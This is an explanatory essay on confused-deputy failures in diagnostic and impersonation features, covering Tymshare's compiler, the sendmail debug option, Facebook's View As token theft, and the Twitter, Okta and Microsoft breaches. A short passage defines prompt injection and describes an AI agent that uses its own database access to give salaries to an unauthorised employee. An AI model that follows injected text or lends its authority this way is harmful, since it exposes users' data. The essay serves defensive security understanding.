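# Diagnostic and impersonation features as attack surfaces in AI agent systems

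## Features that borrow authority, and the confused deputy problem

Most large programs have features that are not part of their ordinary use. Diagnostic features let someone debug, test, preview or inspect a system. Impersonation features let one party see or act as another user, for instance so that support staff can look at the screen a customer is complaining about. Both tend to need more access than the person using them has. That extra access comes from the program's own permissions, an administrator, or the user being impersonated. If the wrong person can benefit from it, the feature becomes a way into the system. Such failures are nearly as old as shared computers, and they matter again now that companies connect language models to email, databases and code.

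The best-known example, and one of the earliest, comes from Norm Hardy's three-page 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. Hardy tells what he calls a "nearly true story" from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a Fortran compiler, which translates source code into a form a machine can execute, and could name a file to receive optional debugging output. Tymshare had also modified the compiler to count which language features people used and write the counts to a statistics file in a system directory called SYSX. To allow this, staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.

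Tymshare kept its billing records in the same directory, SYSX. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler held a license for SYSX. The debugging output then overwrote the billing records. Hardy did not say whether the customer meant harm, but the mechanism would have been the same either way.

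| File | Who may write it | Authority the compiler used | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics, in SYSX | The compiler, under its license; no ordinary customer | The license | Counts recorded, as Tymshare intended |
| Billing, in SYSX | Programs licensed for SYSX, which included the compiler by accident; no ordinary customer | The license, although the customer supplied the name | Billing records lost |
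| The customer's output file | The customer | The customer's own, which passed to the compiler when the customer ran it | Debugging text where the customer wanted it |

The compiler accessed all three files the same way, by giving the operating system a file name and requesting write permission. The operating system granted permission if either authority was sufficient. The request did not record which authority the programmers had intended the compiler to use.

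### Why no line of code was to blame

Hardy looked for the code at fault and could not find any. The routine for debugging output wrote text to a file the customer named, as intended, and it was correct when it was written. It became wrong later, when Tymshare gave the compiler its license so it could record statistics. To foresee the danger, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file, and even then the right fix would not have been clear.

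Most people first think of having the compiler inspect the file name, which would not work because a file name doesn't show who is entitled to use the file. Refusing every file outside the customer's own directory would have blocked customers who had good reasons to send output elsewhere. Refusing everything in SYSX could have blocked someone with proper access who wanted output there, and the directory did not have that name when the author wrote the code. Refusing only the billing file would have required a programmer to revise the compiler whenever another sensitive file was added to the directory.

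Changing the operating system's own rules worked no better. Each clause that let programs open files in a new situation created security holes in previously secure programs, and each restriction broke programs that had worked. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

Hardy attributes the underlying problem to the compiler running "with authority stemming from two sources". A program received all the permissions of the customer who ran it, and the license added Tymshare's. The compiler was therefore a deputy acting partly for the customer and partly for the company. It was confused because the system gave the compiler's programmers no way to specify which authority to use for a particular write.

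Tymshare's engineers then added a system call to "switch hats", which let a program select one of its two authorities before opening a file. A request to write the billing file now failed when the program used the customer's authority, so the call fixed the original problem. But some of Tymshare's applications soon needed more than two hats, other kinds of permission existed besides access to files, and the changes spread through the system. Every programmer also had to remember to switch hats, which was easy to forget.

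A simpler repair is to shrink the compiler's license until it covers only the statistics file. This applies the principle of least privilege, under which each program has only the permissions its task needs. It would have protected the billing records but would not have removed the confusion, as Hardy hinted in an aside reminding readers that the statistics file needs protection too. A customer who named the statistics file as the destination for debugging output would still have destroyed the statistics, because the compiler needed to write there.

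Later retellings tend to make writing billing information part of the compiler's duties, as in *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) and UT Austin's lecture slides, *The Confused Deputy*. This makes the logic cleaner because the compiler has no surplus permission to take away, but it omits how the compiler got its access in the original. There, the compiler had no reason to touch the billing file, and could do so only because someone, for a harmless reason, had granted it permission over a directory when it needed only one file.

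### Object capabilities

Hardy's own solution was to replace file names with object capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a resource and permit its use. ("Capability" here does not mean what an AI model is able to do.) Tymshare would give the compiler a capability to the statistics file when installing it, and the customer would supply another for the debugging output. The compiler would use each one only for its intended purpose. A customer without a capability to the billing file could not pass one to the compiler, so the compiler would not overwrite that file with debugging output and would not need a list of forbidden names.

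Ordinary operating systems have something close to object capabilities. When a Unix program opens a file, it receives a file descriptor, which is a handle to that open file that records whether the holder may read or write. In the version of the compiler example that UT Austin teaches, a small launcher program with limited permissions opens the debugging file and passes the handle to the compiler. If the customer has no right to the file, the launcher fails to open it before the compiler is involved. Miller and colleagues regard file descriptors as only nearly equivalent to object capabilities, because access lists still govern the channel that programs use to pass descriptors to each other.

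Ambient authority, by contrast, is permission a program holds because of what it is and uses without specifying which request it serves. Miller and colleagues compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens automatically for anyone allowed through. Unix file permissions work this way. A program tries to open a file and succeeds or fails without choosing which permission to present. An access control list, which is attached to a file and records who may use it, has the same weakness. If the compiler is on the billing file's list, its request to open the file succeeds no matter who suggested that file. Miller and colleagues trace this to a separation between designation (choosing which resource to act on) and authority (being allowed to act on it). An access-list system handles the two through separate mechanisms, so a deputy can combine one party's choice with another party's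 permission.

Critics have long complained that nobody can take a capability back once someone else holds it, and that nothing stops holders from passing capabilities around. Miller and colleagues answered both complaints. An owner who may want to withdraw access later can hand out a reference to a go-between, which forwards requests to the real resource until the owner switches it off. Recipients still hold the reference after that, but neither they nor anyone they passed it to can use it. In an object-capability system, one program can pass a reference to another only if it already has a reference to that other program, so two groups with no connection between them cannot acquire one.

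Hardy and his colleagues had feared that a system built this way would fill its storage with capabilities. They reported that theirs usually came out smaller than equivalent systems based on access lists, because one mechanism replaced several. Hardy was by then senior architect at Key Logic, the firm behind the capability system KeyKOS, so he was describing his own product. He also warned that systems which added capabilities on top of the older mechanisms sometimes got the disadvantages of both. This is a serious limitation, since hardly anyone gets to rebuild an operating system from scratch.

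A more recent attempt at precision shows where the difficulty sits. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026), a paper on how authority travels through distributed systems, defines a confused deputy by four conditions. Let $U$ be a user, $D$ a deputy, and $(o, r)$ a privilege, that is, a right $r$ over an object $o$, such as writing to the billing file. A confused deputy occurs when:

1. $U$ does not have $(o, r)$;
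2. $D$ does have $(o, r)$;
3. $U$ sends $D$ a request;
4. $D$ exercises $(o, r)$ as a consequence of that request.

The billing file and the statistics file both meet all four conditions, even though the compiler was supposed to update the statistics. The customer had no right to write to the statistics file, but the compiler did, and it updated the file because the customer asked for a compilation. Read literally, the conditions cover any service that does something for its users that they could not do alone. They don't include who chose the target, which is what separates service from misuse. The customer chose the billing file, while Tymshare's programmers chose the statistics file.

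Capabilities handle that difference well when one user makes one request to one program. *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) points out that in a longer chain, a single program may hold several unrelated sources of authority at once and can mix them again. The paper builds on a strict rule under which a request starts with a set of privileges $C_0$ and every later step may use only privileges in that set. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) similarly limits a program that acts for a chain of people to the permissions they all share. Such rules would have stopped the write to the billing file, but also the write to the statistics file, unless Tymshare had treated the latter as a separate request with its own authority. Diagnostic features constantly face this problem, because a log or usage counter serves the operator and usually sits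 where the user may not write.

### The vocabulary of identity and permission

A *principal* is a person, program or service in whose name an action takes place. On Tymshare's machines, the customer was one principal and the company another. A principal proves its identity or permission with a *credential*, which is a secret such as a password, key or token. An *access token* is a credential from a service that lets whoever holds it act with stated permissions, such as permission to read a calendar but not change it.

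Many access tokens are bearer tokens. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a January 2020 internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, explains that the holder of a bearer token can present it without further proof of eligibility. This makes such tokens convenient but dangerous to leave exposed. Like object capabilities, they give permission to whoever holds them, but they are strings of characters that anyone who sees them can copy. Miller and colleagues made the same distinction between capabilities in the strict sense and keys, which a holder can duplicate for anybody. A diagnostic feature that prints the contents of a request may therefore reveal a token that any reader of the output can use.

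The standard distinguishes two ways for one principal to act for another, *impersonation* and *delegation*. If A impersonates B, A receives B's rights within a defined context and is indistinguishable from B there. If B delegates to A, A keeps its own identity and is understood to be acting as B's representative. For delegation, Jones and colleagues describe a composite token that names both the person whose rights are in use and the party using them. The choice matters when something goes wrong. If a support engineer opened a customer's file, a record of delegated actions can show that the engineer did it, whereas a record of impersonated actions may show only that the customer did.

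Jones and colleagues note that a service can limit impersonation in scope or time, or to a single use. Parts of the identity system may also have a record of the impersonation, though the standard does not require one.

The remaining terms come from work with language models. An *AI agent* is a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools, such as a mail program or a database. It usually has its own credentials, its user's, or both. *Prompt injection* occurs when an agent follows text in the material it reads as if that text were an instruction from its user. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) identifies this as one of the main differences from the operating-system case, because the hostile request arrives inside a document, an email or a tool's response, whereas at Tymshare it was an explicit request to a program.

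An agent can also be a confused deputy without any injected text. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an employee with no access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary, without disguising his identity or what he wants. The agent's own account can read the database, so it supplies the figures.

A *sandbox* is an isolated environment meant to stop the code or agent inside it from affecting anything outside. Whether it succeeds depends on which connections and credentials its builders left accessible from inside.

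### What the features are for

The people who maintain software have good reasons to want such features.

Complicated programs fail in ways that their ordinary interface hides, so engineers need debugging features that show intermediate results or run one part of the program alone. Often the fault appears only on one customer's machine with that customer's data, so the debugging has to happen there, close to real secrets.

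Previewing lets people see content before others do, or as others will see it. An author wants to check a page before publishing it. A member of a social network may want to know what a stranger sees on her profile, which Facebook's View As feature was built to show. An accurate preview has to apply someone else's permissions, so a feature that seems only to display content also handles identity.

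Permission testing lets an administrator check whether a given user or role could perform an action, without logging in as each user or waiting for complaints. A good test should report whether access would succeed without providing that access. It is easy to build a test that does both, because the simplest way to find out whether an action is allowed is to attempt it.

Acting as another user mostly helps support staff reproduce problems they cannot see from their own accounts. Programs also do it when one service calls another on a user's behalf.

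Evaluation means testing what an AI model does when given tasks. The evaluation environment consists of the machines, accounts, tasks and scoring used in the test. Evaluators want realistic conditions, which favour working tools and live accounts, but an isolated environment is safer.

Forbidding access does not remove the need for it. *Interview with Eric Allman* (Farrow, 2017) gives an example from Allman, who wrote the mail program sendmail as a student at Berkeley. Someone had copied sendmail to a machine on which Allman had no account, and its administrators demanded that he fix a fault that appeared only there. He offered to work in their office under supervision, but they refused to let him on the machine and kept demanding the repair. So he sent them a new version containing a back door, a hidden way in, and used it to fix the problem. The back door was so convenient that he left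 it in the program and then largely forgot about it. The administrators' refusal left them with less security than supervised access would have.

### A debug option open to strangers

Sendmail, which routed and delivered mail on most machines running Berkeley's version of Unix, also had a debug option that became famous for a different failure. Spafford (1989), in *The Internet Worm*, explained that the option let testers check that mail was arriving, and run programs to display the state of the mail system, without sending a message or logging in separately. Sites found sendmail hard to configure, and many vendors and administrators left the option on. This gave the tester's powers to anyone who could reach the program over the network.

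The Morris worm, a self-copying program, began to spread across the internet on the evening of 2 November 1988, and by early the next morning it was on thousands of machines. *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), the US General Accounting Office's report to Congress, lists four ways it spread: the debug option, a flaw in a program that gave out public information about users, guessed passwords, and trust arrangements between computers on a local network.

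It is uncertain how many thousands of machines the worm infected. The usual figure of 6,000 reportedly began as an estimate that the worm had reached a tenth of the machines at MIT, and someone then applied that fraction to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who questioned users estimated that it infected between 1,000 and 3,000 machines and cost between $100,000 and $10 million. GAO found that the worm had destroyed no files and revealed no data. The losses were computer time and the hours staff spent cleaning up. Because the worm had four routes, not all of the harm can be attributed to the debug option.

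Eichin and Rochlis wrote in *Sendmail Debug Mode* that several people had told Berkeley, at the time of an earlier release, that the debug option was on by default. It was still on in the next release and in Sun's version. MIT's Project Athena and some other sites had turned it off themselves, but sites without the source code were less likely to manage this. In *The Helminthiasis of the Internet*, Reynolds (1989) asked why the fixes had not been installed when so many people knew of the problem. The proposed answers ranged from professional ethics to firmer action by the network's sponsors. Network users told GAO in interviews that several vendors had still not supplied a fix more than a month after the worm.

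System administrators disagreed at the time about what was wrong with the debug option. Brian Kantor, in a message quoted in *Putting trouble-shooting into binaries*, called it invaluable for mail problems and said he used it often. He found it inexcusable that it could start a command interpreter, and considered switching off the whole option just a quick remedy. Lars Poulsen replied in *Worms and fixing blame* that he could tolerate even that power in a debugging feature, though it should probably require a password. He strongly objected to vendors shipping it undocumented and switched on.

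Poulsen seems to have been right about defaults, and Kantor about scope, since checking the mail system's state hardly requires the power to run arbitrary commands. Sendmail's maintainers eventually went further than either man had asked. O'Reilly's *SMTP Debug*, from a later manual, explains that the command works only if a developer deliberately builds it in, and that no official release should ever contain it. The public catalogue of vulnerabilities still lists the flaw, and Tenable's *CVE-1999-0095* (1988) rates it 10 out of 10 on one severity scale and 9.8 on its successor.

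Sources disagree about who added the debug option. Eichin and Rochlis passed on a rumour that sendmail's author had wanted to bypass security on a machine he used for testing, which sounds like a garbled version of Allman's story. Allman told Farrow that his back door was separate, that someone else had added the debug feature, and that when asked to include it in the distribution he had replied, "Are you nuts?" McIlroy (2023), in *Cool talk on Unix and Sendmail history, by Eric Allman*, nevertheless blamed Allman for the back door that the worm used.

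McIlroy also recalled a similar quarrel over uucp, a program for exchanging files between Unix machines. Its author, Mike Lesk, refused to remove a function for running commands remotely, which he had created to help handle a flood of trouble reports. The excuse for distributing it was that the manual described it, which would have met at least the first of Poulsen's objections.

Sendmail and Tymshare's compiler needed different remedies, though both were privileged programs that did something for a person who could not have done it himself. Sendmail also fits the four conditions in *Proof-of-Continuity*. Its debug option worked as designed, without mixing up two authorities, but it was open to strangers. A password would have kept the worm from using the option, because the worm's copies had no claim to be testers. It would not have helped Tymshare, because the customer was entitled to run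 the compiler and to choose an output file. Tymshare's system mixed up two authorities while serving a legitimate user.

### Three questions

Three questions help to tell such incidents apart:

- Who made the request?
- Whose authority did the system use to carry it out?
- What got out?

In the Tymshare case, the request came from a legitimate customer and was carried out under the company's license over SYSX. Strictly speaking, nothing got out, since the harm was the loss of the billing records. In the sendmail case, the request came from an unknown program on another machine and was carried out with the mail program's own permissions, and what got out was control over what the machine would run. So "what got out" has to include powers as well as information. A leaked credential is both, because it is data that also lets its new holder make further requests, for which the first two questions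 have different answers.

The second question is usually the hard one, because logs record the account that performed an action, and under impersonation that account may belong to someone who had no part in it. It also helps to ask who chose the target, because the same program with the same permission can do its job or cause damage depending on who made that choice.

An incident is a confused deputy, the problem Hardy described, only when the system correctly recognises the person asking but applies somebody else's permission to what that person chose. A stronger login does not help there, because designers have to tie each use of authority to the party it came from. Many incidents involving diagnostic features have other causes. Sometimes outsiders can read a secret in a file or on a page without any program using authority on their behalf, and the secret has to be removed and replaced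 with a new one. Sometimes a powerful function never checks who is calling, as with sendmail, and needs authentication or an off switch.

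## Facebook's View As breach, 2017 to 2024

View As let Facebook users check their privacy settings by looking at their own profile as someone else would see it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2019) gives the example of a teenager who selects his parents to check what they can see on his account. In September 2018, attackers used the feature to steal access tokens for about 30 million accounts. Facebook's own servers put the tokens into pages the attackers requested, so the attackers didn't need to guess passwords or trick anyone into clicking a link.

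### Three faults on one page

Facebook uses access tokens to keep people logged in, and a stolen token gave full use of an account. In *Security Update*, Rosen (2018), the company's vice president of product management, traced the vulnerability to a July 2017 change to Facebook's video uploader. Pedro Canahuati, who ran security engineering, added a technical explanation of three separate faults to the same post.

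View As was supposed to be read-only, so a profile seen through it should have had no boxes for posting. But one kind of box, which invited friends to wish someone a happy birthday, still appeared and included an option to post a video.

The second fault was in the uploader behind that option. Parts of Facebook used single sign-on, which creates a new token so that people who have already logged in don't have to log in again. For example, when a person using the mobile app opens another part of Facebook in a browser window, single sign-on creates a token for that window (Facebook, 2018). The uploader used single sign-on when it should not have, and the token it created had the permissions of the mobile app.

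When the uploader appeared inside View As, it also created the token for the wrong person, the user whose view the page was imitating, and left it in the page's code where the viewer could read it. Facebook (2018) gave a hypothetical example on a second call that afternoon. Someone who controlled Alice's account could view it as Bob and get a token for Bob's account without Bob doing anything.

Removing any one of the faults would have prevented the theft:

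| Fault | What Facebook intended | What the viewer would have received without this fault |
|---|---|---|
| A birthday box appeared in View As | A read-only profile | A page with no uploader, and so no token |
| The uploader created a token with the mobile app's permissions | No token from the uploader | A misplaced video option, but no credential |
| The token belonged to the person whose view the page imitated | Tokens only for the viewer | A token for the viewer's own account |

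A token for the viewer's own account would have been nearly harmless, because the viewer was already logged in to it. The second fault has two parts. The uploader created a token it did not need, and it gave that token far too much access. A token that permitted only a video upload would still have been for Bob's account, but it should not have let anyone read his profile or open View As from his account.

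The flaw did not appear on every profile either. According to the court, it depended on whether the profile being previewed showed certain birthday information and greetings. An engineer trying out View As on a test profile could easily have missed it.

The answers to the three questions changed after the first theft. At first, the attacker made the request while logged in to an account they controlled. Facebook's server carried it out using its own authority to issue tokens, which exposed a token for a friend's account. The attacker's next requests carried that token, so Facebook treated them as the friend's and applied the friend's permissions. Those requests exposed personal data and more tokens.

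This made the intrusion hard to reconstruct. When a reporter asked how Facebook could tell an attacker from an account's real owner, Rosen said that investigators were studying the origin and use of the tokens, and that this was "not a simple investigation". Users had even less information, because their settings page listed the devices logged in to their account but would not have shown some uses of a stolen token.

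### How the theft spread

The flaw had existed for about fourteen months when the known attack began. Rosen (2018) dated the start of the unusual spike in activity to 14 September 2018 in his October follow-up, *An Update on the Security Issue*. Facebook noticed the spike and began investigating on 16 September, but determined only on 25 September that it was an attack. It notified law enforcement the next day, closed the hole and began resetting tokens on 27 September, and announced the breach publicly on 28 September.

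On the October press call (Facebook, 2018), a reporter asked whether anyone had considered switching something off in the days between the spike and the diagnosis. Rosen replied that use of the site always varies and that such spikes happen. The company had not ruled out smaller attacks at other times while the flaw existed, so the September dates cover only the attack it found.

The attackers began with a handful of accounts they already controlled. An automated script collected tokens for those accounts' friends, then for the friends' friends, until it had reached about 400,000 people. Some stolen accounts revealed no more tokens when previewed, because their profiles did not meet the conditions for the flaw. But others could each expose many friends, and the attackers used the friend lists of only some of the 400,000 to reach about 30 million people.

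What they obtained varied a good deal:

| People | Information the attackers obtained |
|---|---|
| About 400,000 | The profile as its owner would see it, including timeline posts, friends, groups and the names of recent Messenger conversations |
| 15 million | Name, and phone number, email address or both |
| 14 million | The same, plus details such as birth date, religion, relationship status, work, education, the last 10 places they had checked into or been tagged in, and their 15 most recent searches |
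| 1 million | Nothing |

The script loaded the 400,000 profiles automatically to get the next set of tokens, and Rosen saw no reason to think the attackers wanted what was on them. The attackers could not see the content of private messages, except that if one of the 400,000 users administered a Facebook Page, messages sent to that Page could have loaded too. Facebook found no sign that the attackers had posted as anyone. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, and Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, were among the people affected, according to SecurityWeek's *Several Bugs Exploited in Massive Facebook Hack*.

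### Why the numbers changed

Facebook first put the number of affected accounts at almost 50 million, but by 12 October it had reduced this to about 30 million. Rosen explained that the company had moved quickly to find everyone the flaw might have affected, and that further investigation had confirmed the smaller number. That was a sensible response to an emergency, but Facebook had been inconsistent about how certain the first figure was. On the morning of the announcement, Zuckerberg told reporters that the attack had affected "up to 50 million accounts", while Rosen said on the same call that attackers had taken the tokens for almost 50 million. On 2 October, Rosen (2018), in *Facebook Login update*, still counted 50 million accounts with stolen tokens. He did not explain on the October call how investigators had ruled out the other 20 million.

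Facebook logged out 90 million accounts, the original 50 million plus 40 million whose owners had been looked up with View As during the previous year. Zuckerberg described these 40 million as people who had used View As, but Rosen said on the same call that somebody else had used it to look them up. Rosen's version fits the flaw better, because the token belonged to the person looked up.

Logging people out made any stolen tokens useless. Nobody had to change a password, because the attackers had never had the passwords. The reset also mattered for other companies' apps that let people sign in with Facebook, because the attackers could have used stolen tokens to get into those too. Facebook later said it had found no evidence that they had tried.

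The number of accounts the script passed through remains unsettled. Facebook told the public it was about 400,000. The 2019 court order, drawing on a sworn declaration by Christopher Bream, who led Facebook's security response, gives 69,000 accounts to which the attackers had full access. The same court's *Order Granting Preliminary Settlement Approval*, from November 2020, gives 300,000. These may be counts of slightly different things, but neither order reconciles them.

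The 2019 order also suggests that the attackers collected 29 million people's data by viewing their profiles from their friends' accounts. Facebook, however, said publicly that the attackers had stolen these people's own tokens, and the Irish regulator later reached the same conclusion. This version is more plausible because the stolen data included recent searches, which Facebook does not show to a person's friends. The sources agree that about 29 million people had data taken.

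### Repairs and penalties

Facebook turned off View As entirely while it reviewed the feature's security. In May 2019 it restored only the version that shows people how their profile looks to non-friends. The flaw had not affected that version, which Rosen said had been much more popular than the option to view a profile as a specific person.

Users sued, and in early 2020 the parties proposed a settlement in which Facebook promised to improve its security for five years. *Facebook's Security Commitments* (2020) includes better monitoring and logging of access tokens, and automatic removal of any permission that an application relying on tokens has not used for 90 days. The court noted that Facebook had already adopted seven of the nine commitments voluntarily in response to the breach, and that the other two were older practices. The settlement mainly added a yearly check by an outside assessor.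 Users other than the lead plaintiff kept their right to claim damages separately.

The Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises Facebook's owner Meta under European privacy law, took until 12 December 2024 to adopt its decisions. It fined Meta's Irish subsidiary €251 million. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Inquiries into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited (Token Breach)* divides the fine as follows:

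- €130 million for failing to build adequate data protection into the design of its systems;
- €110 million for failing to protect data by default, because the tokens gave "unnecessarily broad access" to personal data;
- €8 million for leaving required information out of its notification of the breach;
- €3 million for failing to keep a proper record of the facts at the time.

All but €11 million of the total was therefore for design. The commission faulted the company for the vulnerabilities the tokens caused, and also concluded that it had failed to use other, more appropriate safeguards. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission (2024), about 3 million of the 29 million affected accounts were in the European Union and European Economic Area, and the compromised information included children's data. The commission also said that the spike that alerted security staff was in video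 uploads, a detail missing from Facebook's early statements.

The other European regulators raised no objections to the draft decisions. The Irish Examiner's *Meta takes Ireland's data watchdog to court over fine* reported that Meta had filed two cases in Ireland's High Court the following month, apparently against these decisions. The commission cannot collect a fine while a company is challenging it.

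### Confused deputy or inadequate testing?

The breach meets all four conditions that *Proof-of-Continuity* gives for a confused deputy. The attacker had no right to a token for Bob's account, but Facebook's server could create one. The attacker asked the server for a page, and the server created the token while building the page. The attacker also chose the target by selecting whose view to see, much as Tymshare's customer chose the billing file. A stronger login would not have prevented the first theft, because Facebook had correctly identified the account making the request.

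The settlement contains the best evidence for this reading. In it, Facebook promised to remove an internal interface that let a feature create a credential for a user without cryptographic proof that the user had logged in. The published commitments do not state that the video uploader used this interface, but the court counted the interface's removal among the measures Facebook had taken in response to the breach. If the uploader did use it, the server's power to issue tokens was ambient authority, because a feature could get a token for a user just by naming them, without showing that they were present.

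Under the new rule, a feature must present proof of a valid login before it can generate a credential. Alice's session contains proof only that Alice logged in, so a feature that mistakenly tries to create Bob's token from it should get an error. This is close to Hardy's remedy, because the requester must supply the authority along with the name.

Facebook emphasised that the flaw was hard to find. Rosen told reporters that neither the company's code reviews nor its static analysis, which looks for faults in code without running it, had caught the "complex interaction of bugs". Carrier Management (2020) reported that Facebook blamed "unknown and unforeseeable vulnerabilities" in court.

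The people building the video uploader had little reason to think about a privacy preview, and the two features met only on some profiles. Nobody can test every combination of features on a large site, since just 100 features form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. But View As was supposed to be read-only, so a test could have opened it on many different profiles and checked that the page never contained a posting box or a new credential. Such a test could have caught the problem even if its author had never heard of the uploader.

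Whether Facebook could have foreseen the danger is also disputed. Lyngaas (2019), in *Facebook rejects new allegation that it protected employees over users*, reported the plaintiffs' claim that Facebook had known about the token vulnerability for years and protected its own staff from it, but not most users. Facebook called the allegation "absolutely false" and accused the lead plaintiff of misrepresenting the record. TechSpot, summarising a report in The Telegraph, described warnings from employees nine months before the attack. The settlement left these claims unresolved, so they are weak evidence about what Facebook knew.

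The two readings are compatible and explain different parts of the breach. Poor testing across features explains how the faults reached the public site. A stray birthday box could then lead to people losing their accounts because code for drawing part of a page could obtain a powerful credential for someone who had not asked for the page. Some bugs will get past any testing, so I would put more weight on the authority problem.

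Unlike the programmers of Tymshare's compiler, who had no way to tell the operating system which authority they meant to use, Facebook's programmers could have named the viewer but didn't. The regulator's complaint about broad tokens resembles the proposal to narrow the compiler's license. Narrower tokens would have limited the damage, but Alice would still have received Bob's.

### Showing a view and assuming an identity

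A server can show Alice how her profile looks to Bob in two ways. It can simulate the view by keeping Alice as the current user and checking the access rules to find which of her posts Bob may see. Or it can assume Bob's identity, build the page as though he had logged in, and then remove whatever Alice should not see or use.

Assuming Bob's identity lets the preview reuse the code for the real page, so the preview is likely to be accurate. But every component on the page then acts on Bob's behalf unless somebody removes it, including components that other teams add years later. Canahuati wrote that the code "did not remove the composer" for birthday greetings, which suggests that View As worked at least partly this way.

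Facebook had an earlier warning in May 2010, when a feature called Preview My Profile let people see their friends' live chats and pending friend requests. *Facebook patches security hole that exposed users’ instant messages* (Guynn, 2010) reported that the company disabled its chat service while it dealt with the problem. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Facebook publishes chat messages by mistake*, a user who chose a friend's name could see that friend's conversations. The preview was meant to show how the user's profile looked to the friend, but it also included parts of the friend's own session. In 2018, the same kind of mistake exposed a credential that could be used to get more information than appeared on the screen.

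The version of View As that Facebook restored in 2019 avoids much of this danger. It shows what non-friends can see, so it does not need to impersonate any particular person, and a misplaced token would have no obvious account to belong to.

The server can also make previews of a named person's view safer by refusing to change data or issue credentials during the preview. Hiding the buttons is not enough, because the server may still respond to requests for the hidden functions. If programmers write a second set of access rules for previews, the two sets can diverge, and Alice may then wrongly conclude from a preview that a post is private. Programmers can avoid this by using the same rules for real views and previews, with the viewer's name as an input.

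Simulation cannot replace every impersonation feature. A support engineer investigating a fault in Bob's inbox may need to open the inbox itself, and an AI agent that sends email for him has to act on his account. Delegation suits such work better. It gives the engineer or agent a credential that covers only the one task and cannot be used to obtain other credentials.

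## Support files, crash dumps, test accounts and impersonation tokens, 2020 to 2025

Some support work involves changing a customer's account, which a preview can't do. Twitter (now X) gave its support teams internal tools for this. In July 2020, attackers used those tools to take over some of the best-known accounts on the site.

### Twitter's support tools, July 2020

The attack began on the afternoon of 14 July, when callers phoned several employees and claimed to be from Twitter's help desk, responding to a problem with its remote-access software. This account comes from the New York Department of Financial Services, which investigated because the attackers hijacked the accounts of several cryptocurrency companies it regulates. ArentFox Schiff's *NYDFS Issues Report on Twitter Hack* (2020) summarises its findings. Cooley's *Superintendent Linda Lacewell Announces Release of New York State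 Department of Financial Services’ Report* (2020) reports that four employees gave up their login details and that some also approved the second check Twitter required at login.

Not all of these employees could use the account tools. Twitter's *An update on our security incident* (2020) explains that the attackers used the first logins to learn about the company's internal procedures, then went after colleagues who had the tools. They targeted 130 accounts, posted from 45, opened the private messages of 36 and downloaded the stored data of 7. They posted by resetting an account's password and logging in as its owner.

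The attackers promised followers of Barack Obama, Elon Musk and others that they would double any bitcoin they received, and took more than $118,000. They also sold access to accounts with desirable names. They downloaded data only from unverified accounts, so the people who lost the most information were probably not the celebrities.

As in the View As breach, the attackers' authority changed during the attack. Their first requests used an employee's permissions, but after a password reset, Twitter treated their requests as coming from the account owner.

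The department criticised Twitter's access controls and noted that the company had been without a chief information security officer for seven months. Twitter had also added no significant safeguards when its staff began working from home in March. The department, quoted by IT World Canada, was surprised at how easily the attackers had reached tools "allowing them to take over any Twitter user's account".

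In response, Twitter sharply restricted access to the tools and sped up security work it had already planned. ITPro's *New York finance watchdog says Twitter hack proves social media should be regulated* reported that the company had also given employees extra security training.

### Browser recordings at Okta, autumn 2023

Okta runs login services for other companies. When a customer reports a fault, Okta's support staff often ask for an HTTP Archive (HAR) file, which records the traffic between the customer's browser and the websites it visited. An engineer can use the file to reproduce the fault. But Bradbury (2023) warned in *Tracking Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support System* that HAR files can also contain session tokens. These tokens keep a browser logged in and, like those in the View As breach, work for anyone who copies them.

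An intruder had access to files in Okta's support system from 28 September to 17 October 2023. *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023) counted 134 affected customers as of 3 November, less than 1% of Okta's total. The intruder hijacked the sessions of five of these customers, using tokens from browser recordings in those files.

The intruder used a service account (an account for a program rather than a person) that could view and update support cases. An Okta employee had signed in to a personal Google profile on a work laptop, and the browser had saved the service account's password to that profile. Okta thought someone had most likely then broken into the employee's personal Google account or device, but it did not establish this.

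Okta's customers noticed the attack before Okta did. The password manager company 1Password reported suspicious activity on 29 September, one day after the attacker gained access. Okta suspected malware or phishing at 1Password. On 2 October, the security company BeyondTrust told Okta that the fault was probably on Okta's side. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found an attack on its own systems on 18 October. Cloud Security Alliance's *Five Lessons Learned from Okta's Support Site Breach* describes how Cloudflare traced it to a support ticket containing a session token.

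Okta had logs of the downloads but missed them for 14 days because its investigators checked only the entries linked to support cases. The intruder had opened the files from the system's general list, which produced a different type of log entry. On 13 October BeyondTrust gave Okta an IP address the intruder had used, which led Okta to the service account three days later.

Okta disabled the account, revoked the tokens in the stolen recordings and blocked personal Google profiles in the browser on work laptops. It also released a feature, which customers had to turn on, that makes their administrators log in again if their network changes, so a token copied to a different network should stop working. Okta also advised customers to remove credentials from recordings before uploading them.

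### Microsoft's lost signing key, 2023

In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read email from 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, and Nicholas Burns, the ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The main public account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board, a US government body that investigated major security incidents, judged that the group was affiliated with China and engaged in espionage.

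The group had a Microsoft signing key. A login service uses such a key to digitally sign each token it issues, and other services accept the token if the signature is genuine. Someone with the key can therefore make valid tokens for other people's accounts without knowing their passwords or contacting the login service.

Microsoft created this key in 2016 for consumer accounts, such as personal Outlook addresses, and intended to retire it in March 2021. But it was still replacing consumer keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them in 2021 after the manual process contributed to a major outage. Staff received no alert that an old key was still active.

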